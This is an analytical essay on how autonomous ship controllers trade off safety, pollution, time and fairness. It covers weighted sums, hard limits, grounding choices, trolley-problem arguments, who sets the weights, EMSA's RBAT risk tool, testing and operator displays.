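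But with real numbers, exact ties almost never happen. Suppose one route takes 6 hours with a 1.000 in a million chance of a death, and another takes 60 hours with a 0.999 in a million chance. A strict order selects the 60-hour route. If staying in port is also an option, the ship never sails, because staying avoids all of the voyage's risk of death. In practice the first interest settles almost every choice, so pollution, cargo and time rarely affect the outcome even though the order includes them.

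Treating small differences in danger as ties is the obvious fix, but it can produce a cyclic ranking, in which option A ranks above B, B above C, and C above A. In the following example, the controller ignores differences of less than one in a million.

| Route | Chance of a death | Time |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 in a million | 9 hours |
| B | 1.8 in a million | 8 hours |
| C | 2.6 in a million | 7 hours |

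The controller ranks route B above route A because the two count as equally safe and B is faster. It ranks C above B for the same reason. But it ranks A above C because the difference in danger between those two is large enough to count, so every route has another ranked above it.

The controller can break the circle by comparing every route with the safest one. A and B are both close enough to the safest, so the ship takes B. But if we add a route D with a chance of 0.7 in a million and a time of 20 hours, B is no longer close enough, and the ship switches to A. It is odd that a route the ship never takes can change its choice, but this is perhaps tolerable, and much better than never leaving port.

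*Good seamanship trajectory planner for autonomous ships*, a 2025 Autonomous Ship Conference talk, introduces a method that "prioritizes safety over efficiency". The method measures safety by collision and grounding risks, based on a safety domain around the ship that changes with the situation. "Prioritizes" could mean anything from a strict order to a large weight. An owner or inspector who hears that a system puts safety first should ask what it does when one option is slightly safer but much worse in every other way.

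### The option that no weights select

Weighted sums have a different blind spot. Imagine a strait with a village on each side. A ship can pass near the southern shore, near the northern one, or down the middle, where crossing traffic makes an accident more likely. The expected harm to each village is:

| Track | Harm to the northern village | Harm to the southern village |
|---|---|---|
| South | 0 | 1 |
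| Middle | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| North | 1 | 0 |

All three options are Pareto-optimal, meaning no other option would help one village without hurting the other. The middle track may well be the fairest, because neither village suffers more than 0.6, but no choice of weights gives it the best weighted sum.

If the weights on the two villages are *n* and *s*, the totals are *s* for the southern track, 0.6(*n* + *s*) for the middle one and *n* for the northern one. The smaller of *n* and *s* can't exceed their average, 0.5(*n* + *s*), so one of the outer tracks has a lower total than the middle one unless both weights are zero. With both weights equal to 1, the totals are 1, 1.2 and 1.

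A designer who tried every pair of weights would never find the middle track. They could find it by setting a hard limit of 0.7 on the harm to either village, or by minimising the harm to whichever village suffers more. Squaring each harm before adding also works, because the middle track then scores 0.72 and the outer tracks score 1. The problem comes from counting each cost in proportion to the harm, and a nonlinear cost function can avoid it.

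Someone who cares only about total harm will reply that it is right to reject the middle track, because its total harm is 1.2 rather than 1. Ships could also alternate between the two shores, so that each village suffers 0.5 on average, which is better for both than the middle track. Alternating works well for noise or exhaust fumes, but less well for a large oil spill, which would harm only one village even if both had faced the same chance of it.

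### Finding the options first and choosing later

Pareto methods avoid this blind spot by searching for a set of good options before anyone chooses one. Szłapczyński and Ghaemi designed such a planner for encounters between ships. It aims to minimise collision risk, extra fuel and extra time.

The planner starts with many candidate tracks, each a series of course changes and their start times. By default, each change is one of 21 values ranging from 60 degrees to port to 60 degrees to starboard. Apart from "no change", the smallest is 15 degrees. The planner combines and alters the better tracks over many rounds, and repairs those that would hit something or break the COLREGs. It keeps the Pareto-optimal tracks, meaning those that no other track beats on all three aims, but throws out any whose risk exceeds a threshold.

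One of the remaining tracks must then be chosen. Szłapczyński and Ghaemi rule out asking a human, because the ship may need a safe plan within one to three minutes. The software instead uses trade-off factors that reflect the mission "defined by the ship owners", so the owner in effect sets weights for this last step.

The factors also shape the search, which can again remove the fair option. In the type of method that inspired theirs, the designer gives a range of acceptable exchange rates, and the planner discards an option if another has a lower weighted total at both ends of the range. In the strait, if the weight on the northern village is 1 and the weight on the southern one ranges from 0.8 to 1.25, the southern track's total is 0.8 at one end and 1.25 at the other, while the middle track's is 1.08 and 1.35. The planner would therefore discard the middle track before the final choice.

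The paper presents a design and simulations of the ship's engine and motion, but no simulations of the planner in an encounter, so it offers little evidence that the approach works at sea. The approach seems more promising for voyage planning, where there are hours to make a decision. A master, who has to approve the plan anyway, could compare four or five Pareto-optimal routes and see how much danger each saved hour would add.

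### When every option breaks the limit

If every option breaks a hard limit, a controller that discards such options has none left. Designers usually handle this by letting the software break the limit at a penalty that grows with the size of the breach. This keeps the breach as small as possible, but the penalty is a weight again, and the software may choose the breach that is smallest in metres rather than the least harmful one.

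This can happen when currents are stronger than the engine. Doering, Wiggert and colleagues (2023), in *Stranding Risk for Underactuated Vessels in Complex Ocean Currents*, studied vessels with so little propulsion that currents can push them into shallows whatever they do. They found that at least 5.04% of free-floating vessels in the Northeast Pacific would strand within 90 days. Their controller replans daily with a new forecast, and in simulations it kept the vessel safe with high probability but not certainty. For such a vessel, a rule against entering shallow water can only be a limit on the probability of entering it.

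A merchant ship gets into the same position when its engine fails near the coast. *Maritime Emergency Preparedness*, an analysis of traffic in Norwegian waters, puts the frequency of drifting at about 0.15% of registered transits, or 150 to 165 cases a year. Most of these ships presumably restart their engines or get a tow in time, but drifting is common enough that a designer should plan for it.

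Suppose a ship with nobody aboard has lost its main engine and is drifting ashore in a gale. Its small bow thruster can't keep it off the coast but can steer it to one of two places. In a sandy bay, it would spill 20 tonnes of oil and have a one in 100,000 chance of killing somebody on the beach. On an empty, rocky headland, it would spill 2,000 tonnes but kill nobody. A limit that forbids grounding rules out both places. A strict priority for life sends the ship to the headland, spilling an extra 1,980 tonnes of oil to avoid a risk worth $87 at the official value of life. A weighted sum would choose the bay, as would almost everyone, unless its price for spilled oil were absurdly low.

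Blindheim's thesis, *Risk-aware decision-making and control of autonomous ships* (2023), presents a proof-of-concept controller for ship emergencies, built with Gros and Johansen. It uses model predictive control to handle path planning and the emergency together by minimising risk-based costs. When a fault such as a failed thruster suddenly makes the ship harder to steer, the controller searches for the trajectory with the lowest risk of grounding.

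That is the right aim while the ship can still stay afloat. But a controller that counts only the risk of grounding can't choose between the bay and the headland when the ship is certain to ground in either place. It would also need to estimate the harm to people, the coast and the ship. The team's later work doesn't fill this gap. The analysis behind *Risk-based supervisory control for autonomous ship navigation* leaves out deaths and pollution, and assumes that the ship can carry out emergency measures or hand control to people once the risk passes a threshold set by people ashore. Handing over control may be the best available answer, but a person would then have to make the same choice, perhaps in ten minutes.

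Tsolakis's *Rule-compliant and Fault-Tolerant Motion Planning* addresses an earlier step. Its methods detect a fault, estimate how much control the vessel still has and use that estimate to plan its track. A controller needs this information to determine whether the vessel can reach the bay.

Older work on crewed ships comes closer to comparing the harm. *Intentional Grounding of Disabled Ships* (Amdahl and Hellan, 2004) describes a system to help a master and experts ashore decide whether to run a damaged ship aground on purpose. Grounding can be the least bad outcome because a crew may be able to unload the oil safely in sheltered water, while a sunken tanker can leak for years. In one scenario, a tanker in the northern North Sea strikes a floating object, takes on water and has a jammed rudder as heavy weather approaches. The people in charge choose a sheltered place with a mapped stranding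 site rather than the open sea.

The system estimates how far the seabed would push into the hull, which tanks would break, and how tides and waves would make the damage worse. A full simulation would have taken weeks with the computers of the time. Amdahl and Hellan therefore proposed calculating the resistance of typical hulls in advance, so that the system could give an answer within seconds. The system multiplies the size of each possible spill by its probability, adds the results and checks whether the total is below an acceptance limit. Another version checks the average spill and an extreme spill against separate limits.

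These estimates remain useful even if every site fails the test. If the limit is an expected spill of 10 tonnes, and the expected spills at the two sites are 20 and 2,000 tonnes, the system has still shown which site is better. A designer who wants hard limits should therefore keep the estimates of harm, so that the ship can compare its options when it can no longer satisfy the limits. The system doesn't fully solve the problem of the bay, though, because an oil index doesn't include people on the beach.

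### How far trolley problems help

The drifting ship resembles a trolley problem, a philosophical thought experiment about harm. In Philippa Foot's original version, a trolley's brakes fail, and the driver can either stay on the track and kill five workers or steer onto another and kill one. Most people think the driver may steer, but that a surgeon may not kill one patient to save five others with that patient's organs, although the numbers are the same.

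Critics doubt that we can learn anything about real vehicles from such cases. Keeling (2019), in *Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, answers four of their arguments. The first is that the cases won't happen. Keeling cites Johannes Himmelreich, who argues that a car slow enough to make a meaningful choice can usually avoid the dilemma, while a car too fast to avoid it has too little control to choose. This argument is strong for cars but not for ships, because a drifting ship may have ten minutes or more, and enough steering to choose where it grounds but not to avoid the shore.

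Keeling also thinks the cases would matter even if they never happened. He compares them to the ideal gas law, which describes a gas that doesn't exist but helps predict how real gases behave. Together, the trolley driver and surgeon cases suggest to designers that the amount of harm isn't all that matters.

The difference between causing harm and allowing it may matter. In another of Keeling's examples, a motorcyclist is skidding towards a crowd, and a self-driving car could save the crowd by driving into him. Keeling thinks the car may simply brake, since it would be too demanding to require it to kill the motorcyclist. A ship drifting towards a village is more like the trolley than like the passing car, because the ship itself is the danger and its owner sent it to sea. The owner might argue that steering it towards a less crowded shore would harm the people there, while letting it drift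 would only allow harm, but switching off the thruster wouldn't make the owner any less responsible.

The second argument is that the outcomes in trolley cases are certain, while real vehicles face risks. Sven Nyholm and Jilles Smids consider reasoning about risk a different kind of reasoning. Keeling replies that a controller which multiplies probabilities by values still needs the values, and that trolley cases help to find them. This seems right as far as it goes, since a designer has to know how a death compares with an oil spill before calculating the expected harm of either.

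The third argument is that answers from trolley cases assume explicit, top-down programming. That assumption fits a controller with a written cost function, so the argument counts mainly against using those answers for trained networks. The fourth is that the choice of values is a political question that calls for a compromise between the people affected. But people negotiating a compromise need reasons for their positions, and thought experiments can supply some.

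Nyholm (2023) reports further objections in *Ethical Accident Algorithms for Autonomous Vehicles and the Trolley Problem*. John Harris argues that society should settle matters of life and death through careful moral and legal deliberation, not gut reactions to cartoons, and that machines should not judge who deserves to die. Nassim JafariNaimi thinks the trolley comparison reduces ethics to counting. Harris's objection applies more to surveys such as the Moral Machine experiment than to philosophers who use the cases to test principles.

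Nyholm favours combining several methods, and concludes that comparing self-driving cars with trolleys is always useful, since even the differences show what matters. That is a low standard, because almost any comparison would meet it. His chapter also includes a case by Frances Kamm that suits ships better than the trolley does. Someone must program a self-driving ambulance in advance, either always to put speed first, even if it hits pedestrians, or never to do so. Like a ship's designer, the programmer chooses a policy for many journeys without knowing who will be in the way.

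A designer can't use trolley cases to decide where to set a limit on risk, however, because everyone in them knows what will happen. Someone may conclude from them that a ship must never kill one person to save money for others. If that rule bans every action with any chance of killing someone, the ship can't leave port, but if it bans only actions sure to kill someone, it allows a 99% chance of death. The designer needs a number between the two.

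## Who sets the weights and how they are checked

In the published designs, the engineers chose that number and every weight in the cost function. Under the MASS Code, the applicant and the flag state's authority agree on the risk criteria for each ship, but that agreement doesn't determine who sets the weights in the ship's software.

### Six possible authorities

| Candidate | What it knows best | What it would gain | Whom it answers to |
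|---|---|---|---|
| Owner | The route, the cargo and the cost of delay | Faster, cheaper voyages | Shareholders, charterers, insurers |
| Manufacturer | How the software behaves on many ships | Sales | Customers and perhaps the courts |
| Classification society | Technical standards and common faults | Fees from owners and shipyards | Its clients, and the flag states it inspects for |
| Flag state | The accident record of its own ships | Registration fees | Its own citizens, who may live far from the route |
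| Coastal state | Its waters, wildlife and people | Safety, without paying for most of the delay | Its residents |
| IMO | What governments and industry report to it | Uniform rules | Its member states |

The owner and the manufacturer know the ship best, but a bad setting mostly harms others, as in the earlier shortcut example. A manufacturer can learn from a whole fleet but may keep the lessons to itself. Menon and Alexander (2018), in *Ethics and the safety of autonomous systems*, describe this problem in the car industry, where companies compete on safety and so have a commercial reason not to share known faults.

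A flag state can overrule both, but owners choose their flag, and a state that demands more caution than its rivals may lose ships to them. A coastal state is biased toward caution, because it benefits from it and bears little of the expense. But the law of the sea generally stops it from imposing its own design or equipment standards on foreign ships that only pass through its waters, and a controller's weights would probably count as design. It can set conditions for entering its ports, or ask the IMO to adopt areas that ships must avoid, which a controller can treat as hard limits. The IMO could set the same weights for every ship, but it might be slow to update them, since it used a 1998 value of life into the 2020s.

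It seems best for public authorities to decide how much danger to outsiders is acceptable to save an hour, and for owners to weigh their own losses. A risk assessment tool that DNV developed for the European Maritime Safety Agency (EMSA) makes a similar division. *The Risk-Based Assessment Tool (RBAT) method description* (Kvinnesland, Hoem and colleagues, 2025) fixes the severity scales for harm to people and the environment, but lets each company adjust the scales for damage to the ship and delay.

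Fixing only the danger weight in a cost function isn't enough, because the owner can offset it by raising the weight on time. If the owner in the first example doubles the weight on an hour to 2, the short passage totals 18 and the deep one 19.2, so the ship goes past the shoals even with a danger weight of 60. The authority would have to fix the ratio between the two weights or set a hard limit.

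Participants in a Finnish workshop discussed how to rank these interests during a 25-minute round table on ethical AI and oversight (*MASS 2020 Workshop*, 2020). On a shared online board, they asked how to prioritise human life, the environment and cargo, whether protecting life should be an "untouchable priority", how to value environmental disasters, and how to count the people at risk on a coast. One participant asked whether human navigators have a guideline for choosing between a collision and a grounding. The participant suggested that ships' software could follow such a guideline if it exists, and asked why software should raise more ethical concern if it doesn't. One reason is that a programmer has to settle the choice in advance, whereas a master can wait until it arises.

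The board contains no agreed answer, and its summary space still has only the template text. One note proposes a procedure for moving from values to principles, then to rules, and finally to practical guidelines.

### Turning a value into a rule that testers can check

Silva Junior, Marsso and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalizing Human Values in the Requirements Engineering Process of Ethics-Aware Autonomous Systems*, work out such a procedure in detail. They turn values into social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural requirements through four activities:

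1. **Elicit.** Engineers ask the people concerned which values matter, and choose something observable to stand for each one. A patient's consent might stand for autonomy, for example.
2. **Model.** They write each value as a goal, with its source, the conditions in which it applies and the tasks that would fulfil it.
3. **Analyse.** Software translates the goals and tasks into rules of the form "when this happens, then do that within a set time, unless there is an exception", and searches the rules for conflicts.
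4. **Negotiate.** People resolve the conflicts, record their reasons and revise the goals.

The software checks for vacuous conflicts, in which a rule can never apply without breaking another, and situational conflicts, which arise only in some circumstances.

As an illustration, with invented figures, suppose a ship must "protect the marine reserve" and "arrive on time". The reserve's managers are mainly worried about noise and about ships hitting whales, so the group uses speed as the observable measure. The owner regards more than 30 minutes as late. The engineers write two rules:

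- When the ship enters the reserve, then slow to 8 knots or less within 5 minutes.
- When the expected delay exceeds 30 minutes, then speed up to 14 knots within 5 minutes.

These rules conflict if the ship is late while inside the reserve. If the route crossed 12 nautical miles of reserve and the timetable assumed 14 knots throughout, the conflict would occur on every voyage. The crossing takes 51 minutes at 14 knots and 90 minutes at 8, so obeying the first rule would make the ship 39 minutes late and trigger the second.

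The group decides that the reserve comes first. It adds "unless the ship is in the reserve" to the second rule, and requires the ship to send the port a new arrival time instead. The first rule gets an exception for avoiding a collision or reaching people in distress. The owner moves the departure forward by 40 minutes. Somebody notices that a ship at 14 knots covers more than a mile in 5 minutes, so the first rule should take effect before the ship reaches the boundary. Testers can now simulate a thousand crossings and count the minutes above 8 knots that no exception covers, whereas they had no way to test the instruction "protect the marine reserve".

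The procedure doesn't show that 8 knots is a better limit than 10, and it can't detect a missing rule if nobody raised the value behind it. Silva Junior and colleagues distinguish non-negotiable "hard ethics", such as safety requirements, from "soft ethics", such as privacy and fairness, which allow trade-offs. Whoever assigns the reserve to one of these groups settles much of the outcome before the negotiation starts.

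So far, Silva Junior and colleagues have tried the method only on a network of medical sensors. The software found that outdoor tracking already under way conflicted with a patient's withdrawal of consent to some monitoring. Two requirements experts and the system's engineer then negotiated a solution. The engineer objected that switching off the sensors would defeat the system's main purpose. The three agreed to anonymise the data and change how the sensors transmit it, and they removed the requirement that restricted outdoor tracking. No patient took part in the negotiation. An owner and a manufacturer could drop the reserve's speed limit through the same process if nobody from the coast took part.

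### Deciding in advance which value comes first where

In AIhub's *Designing value-aligned autonomous vehicles* (2025), Astrid Rakow of the German Aerospace Center and four colleagues propose "conflict-sensitive design" for road vehicles. Engineers already define the conditions in which a vehicle may drive itself, such as road type and weather. The group would also have them define which values take priority in those conditions and when the vehicle must hand the decision to somebody else. Some rankings, such as safety before comfort, would hold everywhere. Others would depend on the journey, so that punctuality comes before saving energy on the way to an important meeting but not on a leisure trip. When neither value has clear priority, the vehicle may defer to its passenger or a fleet manager.

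A ship could use the same scheme to put protecting the reserve ahead of keeping to schedule in the breeding season, and allow a trade-off between the two in winter. Handing over difficult cases is less satisfactory at sea, because the fleet manager who receives them works for the owner, who has a stake in the outcome.

The proposal also covers conflicts that arise only because one vehicle misjudges another's intentions. The simulated ships in the Lighthouse study had this kind of problem when they turned in response to each other's turns, and no ranking of values within one ship would have solved it. The researchers want designers to collect such scenarios from the start and use them to refine the rankings. This seems sensible, but the article reports no trial of the framework.

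### Lower total risk, but for whom?

Regulators often require risks to be "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). An owner must keep reducing a risk until the next measure would cost too much for the safety it adds. According to Menon and Alexander, much of the guidance outside the nuclear industry applies this test to a system's overall risk and offers little help in balancing the individual risks within it. A design can therefore pass the test even if it shifts risk from one group to another.

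The invented figures below show the expected deaths per million voyages for a crewed ship and three possible replacements that still carry a crew.

| Design | Crew | People on fishing boats | Coastal residents | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present ship | 7 | 4 | 2 | 13 |
| Lowest total | 1 | 7 | 1 | 9 |
| Equal improvement | 6 | 3 | 1 | 10 |
| Largest risk first | 4 | 4 | 2 | 10 |

If all three replacement designs cost the same, a test of total risk would select the first, although it nearly doubles the danger to people on fishing boats, who gain nothing from the ship. Menon and Alexander argue that designers must explicitly justify such a transfer of risk even when total risk falls. The other two designs follow patterns that Menon and Alexander call "fairness in improvement", which reduces every risk by a similar amount, and "fairness in outcome", which reduces the largest risks first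 to bring all risks to a similar level.

They link fairness in improvement to copying human behaviour, so that the risks stay in proportion. Equal reductions would change the proportions. In the table, the crew's risk is now 3.5 times that of coastal residents, but it would be six times as high after equal reductions. Each of the fairer designs also results in one more death per million voyages than the first design. That difference seems defensible here, but ten more deaths would be much harder to defend.

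The total is especially misleading for a ship with nobody aboard. Removing the crew in the example eliminates 7 of the 13 expected deaths, so the owner could double the expected deaths among everyone else, from 6 to 12, and still report an improvement.

People exposed to a transferred risk have often not agreed to it and may not know how the system makes its choices. Menon and Alexander suggest that in some fields, such as cars, certification should include an explanation of the system's ethical behaviour. They also propose an "ethics case", a structured argument with evidence, to accompany the safety case that engineers write for regulators. It would have to support five claims:

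- The engineers followed professional standards of conduct.
- The ethical requirements are clear and fit the law and norms of the place of use.
- The design preserves the intent of those requirements.
- The system behaves as they require.
- The engineers have found any remaining conflicts and reduced them as far as is reasonably practicable.

The second claim is difficult for a ship that passes several countries, since their norms may differ. It would at least give people on those coasts a document to challenge.

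### EMSA's tool and software failures

DNV developed EMSA's tool between 2020 and 2024 to help national authorities in the EU assess early designs for autonomous ships. The European Commission's *Union submission to the 107th session* (2023) suggested it to the IMO's safety committee. Analysts using the tool describe the voyage and the functions that software or remote operators perform, work out how each function could become unsafe, and check what would prevent an accident.

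EMSA's *Specific MASS concepts & risk evaluation technique proposed for testing the RBAT* (2021) abandons the usual method of multiplying probability by severity for autonomous ships, because software causes many of the failures. Kvinnesland, Hoem and Parker (2024), in *RBAT Part 3 Final Report*, explain that such faults may be in a system from its first day and stay hidden until particular circumstances occur. For example, a programming error might matter only when a strong current and two crossing ships coincide. The ship could sail safely for years before meeting these conditions and then fail every time they occurred, so its earlier record would be a poor measure of the danger.

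The tool uses three other factors:

- **Exposure** to conditions that make an accident possible, such as shallow water or traffic. It is low below 1% of operating time and high above 10%.
- **Severity** of the worst credible outcome, after allowing for restrictions such as speed limits.
- **Strength of the safeguards**. One effective safeguard that works whatever the cause of the failure earns a "medium" rating, two earn "high" and three "very high".

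Safeguards count separately only if they are independent. If an operator could respond to a problem in three ways but would learn of it only from one radar, the three responses count as one safeguard. As in Formal Safety Assessment, cost then matters only for risks between an upper and a lower limit.

This approach can reveal dangers that an average would hide. In an example from Kvinnesland and colleagues, a 5-knot speed limit in harbour makes a collision with another ship much less severe, but hitting a rowing boat can still kill several people. Kayaks and similar craft may also not appear on radar, which leaves fewer safeguards. The remaining risk may therefore be higher for people in small craft than for people on large ships, even though the ship meets small craft less often.

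The severity scales contain value judgements too. They put one death on the same level as long-lasting pollution that reaches some distant areas, and two deaths on the same level as two hundred. The tool has no separate scale for cargo.

It is also a poor check on weights. DNV's team lists incomplete requirements among the causes of hidden faults, so analysts could treat a badly chosen weight as such a fault. But they would then look for safeguards such as a grounding alarm, which may stop a ship that is about to hit a rock but not one that runs slightly too much risk on every voyage.

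Dropping probability conflicts with the risk models in earlier sections. Hoem (2022), in *Risk Assessment in the Design phase of Maritime Autonomous Ships*, also concludes that accurate numerical estimates aren't feasible for such ships, because data are scarce and the software is complex. Hoem later helped write the method for EMSA, so this isn't independent support. The case for dropping probability is strong for software faults and weaker for engine failures, where records exist, and the tool lets analysts use probabilities when software isn't the cause. A controller could likewise use a probability for a blackout, though it can't reliably estimate one for its own programming errors.

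### DNV's requirement for a way out

DNV and the Norwegian Maritime Authority require evidence that a ship has adequate fallback functions, according to Kvinnesland and colleagues. These functions bring the ship to the safest possible state when it can no longer operate within its intended conditions. In one example from the tool, the software first tries to avoid the danger and then to hold the ship's position. If that fails, an operator ashore can take over with a joystick, control the thrusters one by one, or shut them down and let the ship drift while preparing to anchor or call a tug.

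Choosing a fallback also means choosing between interests. A ship that holds position in a busy channel may stay off the rocks but block a ferry, while one that drifts clears the channel but may endanger the coast. Analysts should therefore ask whom each fallback protects as well as whether it works.

DNV writes standards, certifies ships and developed the tool that authorities may use to assess them. It has the expertise for all three jobs, but a mistaken assumption could pass through every stage. Notes from the Finnish workshop suggest that states should closely monitor the organisations that certify ships for them, and that those organisations should run comparative tests with one another.

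### Testing the controller and its weights

Johansen, Blindheim and colleagues (2023), in *Development and testing of a risk-based control system for autonomous ships*, verified a controller against safety and performance requirements. They used temporal logic to score each simulated voyage against these requirements, and a Gaussian process, a type of statistical model, to estimate the score in conditions that were not simulated and the uncertainty of that estimate.

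Suppose a ship must stay at least 200 metres from shallow water. In simulation it has 150 metres to spare in a light wind and 30 in a strong one. The model might then estimate a margin of 70 metres, give or take 40, for a wind in between, and 10 metres, give or take 50, for a gale. Testers would simulate the gale next, because the ship might break the requirement there. They continue until the estimates give them statistical confidence that the margin stays above zero in all the conditions they want to cover. A violation is still possible, and the result depends on how realistic the simulator is.

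The researchers compared their controller with data from an existing crewed ship on two coastal routes and found that its speed and manoeuvring were similar. This suggests basic competence, but it doesn't show that the controller is safer than a crew, or that either gives enough weight to the coast. A controller whose owner had set a low danger weight could also satisfy the 200-metre requirement on every voyage with only one metre to spare.

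Inspectors can look for this by repeating the same voyages with different weights. In the choice between the shoals and the deep passage, a ship takes the deep passage only if its danger weight is above 37.5. A 7% cut is enough to send a ship with a weight of 40 past the shoals, while a ship with a weight of 60 would need a cut of more than 37%. A routine software update could change the first ship's choice, so the inspector should ask for a larger margin or a hard limit.

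A weight can also mislead if it has little effect on how a ship sails. In the Arctic study, the weight on whales hardly affected speeds. An owner could advertise a weight like that as protection for wildlife without slowing down.

Staffing needs the same kind of test. In one step of EMSA's tool, analysts change how closely people supervise the ships. If one operator has to watch two ships enter port at once, analysts may no longer be able to count safeguards that depend on constant attention. The company can stagger the arrivals or design safeguards that work without it.

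### What a remote operator needs to see

A failed sensor can set off an alarm, but a bad trade-off usually won't, because the software is doing what its designers intended. An operator who waits for alerts may therefore never notice it, and one who watches continuously will notice it only if the display shows what the ship is giving up.

*Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human–Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* (Zhang, Xu and Guedes Soares, 2025) covers 100 studies of autonomous ships. Operators can take over when they shouldn't, fail to take over when they should, or take over at the wrong time. The review recommends showing them the reasons for a decision, the variables and weights behind it, how uncertain it is, and a ranked list of alternatives they can carry out. Displays can also show which collision rule the software is applying and how well the manoeuvre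 complies with it.

For the ship near the shoals, a useful display might read: "Short passage chosen. Saves 3 hours. Danger score 0.10, against 0.02 in deep water. Deep passage preferred if danger weight exceeds 37.5; current weight 20. Last chance to change: 25 minutes." The operator can judge this without reading the code. A display with only the planned track and a green light would not show the trade-off, and the total weighted score of each route would mean little to anyone.

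Reaching the operator in time is harder. One proposal in the review has a single operator supervise six ships in quiet waters, with about ten minutes per ship each hour. In the other 50 minutes, a ship at 12 knots covers ten nautical miles and may pass the point where the two routes divide. The software would have to call the operator before that point whenever a choice was close or unusually dangerous. Too many calls would overload the operator, and Zhang and colleagues report that it is hard to monitor even one crewless ship with current displays.

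Explanations improve operators' understanding more reliably than their trust, and what people say about trust may not match what they do. In one simulator study, 82.5% of cadets and 66.6% of experienced navigators reported only slight trust in the systems, but many kept relying on compromised ones, partly because instructors had set up the simulator and trainees rarely questioned it. Operators may similarly defer to a set of weights because it has been approved. Most of the evidence comes from prototypes and simulators, so nobody knows how well explanatory displays would work over months of uneventful watches.

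### What an investigator would need

Neil Salter of the marine engineers' institute IMarEST explains in *Accountability in an autonomous era* (Andrews, 2024) that accident investigators ask what information people had and what they did with it. He expects the law to require ships to keep data on the seabed, shipping lanes, the distances to other vessels, how the ship was operated and how the algorithms processed the information.

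To judge a trade-off, investigators would also need the options the controller rejected, the value of each term in their scores, the weights and limits in force, and who had approved them. They could then rerun the decision with different weights to look for the cause, which they couldn't do from a record of the final course alone. If the ship would have taken the deep passage with a danger weight of 60, the weight deserves scrutiny. If it would have gone past the shoals with any plausible weight, the fault probably lies in the chart, the sensors or the risk model.

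The records should also show what the operator saw, when, and how they responded. Responsibility may shift during a voyage. Ross Macfarlane of MASSPeople, whom Andrews also interviewed, describes a possible system in which a control centre without approval for the next country's waters would have to hand the ship over to another centre. He suggests borrowing the role of "accountable manager" from aviation, so that one named person answers to the regulators. Salter thinks insurers might try to recover their losses from whoever wrote the algorithms, while Macfarlane wonders whether the company that combined the systems should be responsible instead.

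Manufacturers may resist handing over these records. Participants in the Finnish workshop saw a strong conflict between transparency and business secrets, and one suggested that the IMO discuss different levels of transparency. A manufacturer could give investigators and the flag state the full calculations in confidence, and publish only the hard limits and the ratio between the weights for danger and delay. People on the coast need those figures to object to a setting before an accident happens. Other owners also need to know about faults because, according to Salter, a flawed algorithm could lead to an immediate block on every autonomous ship that uses it.
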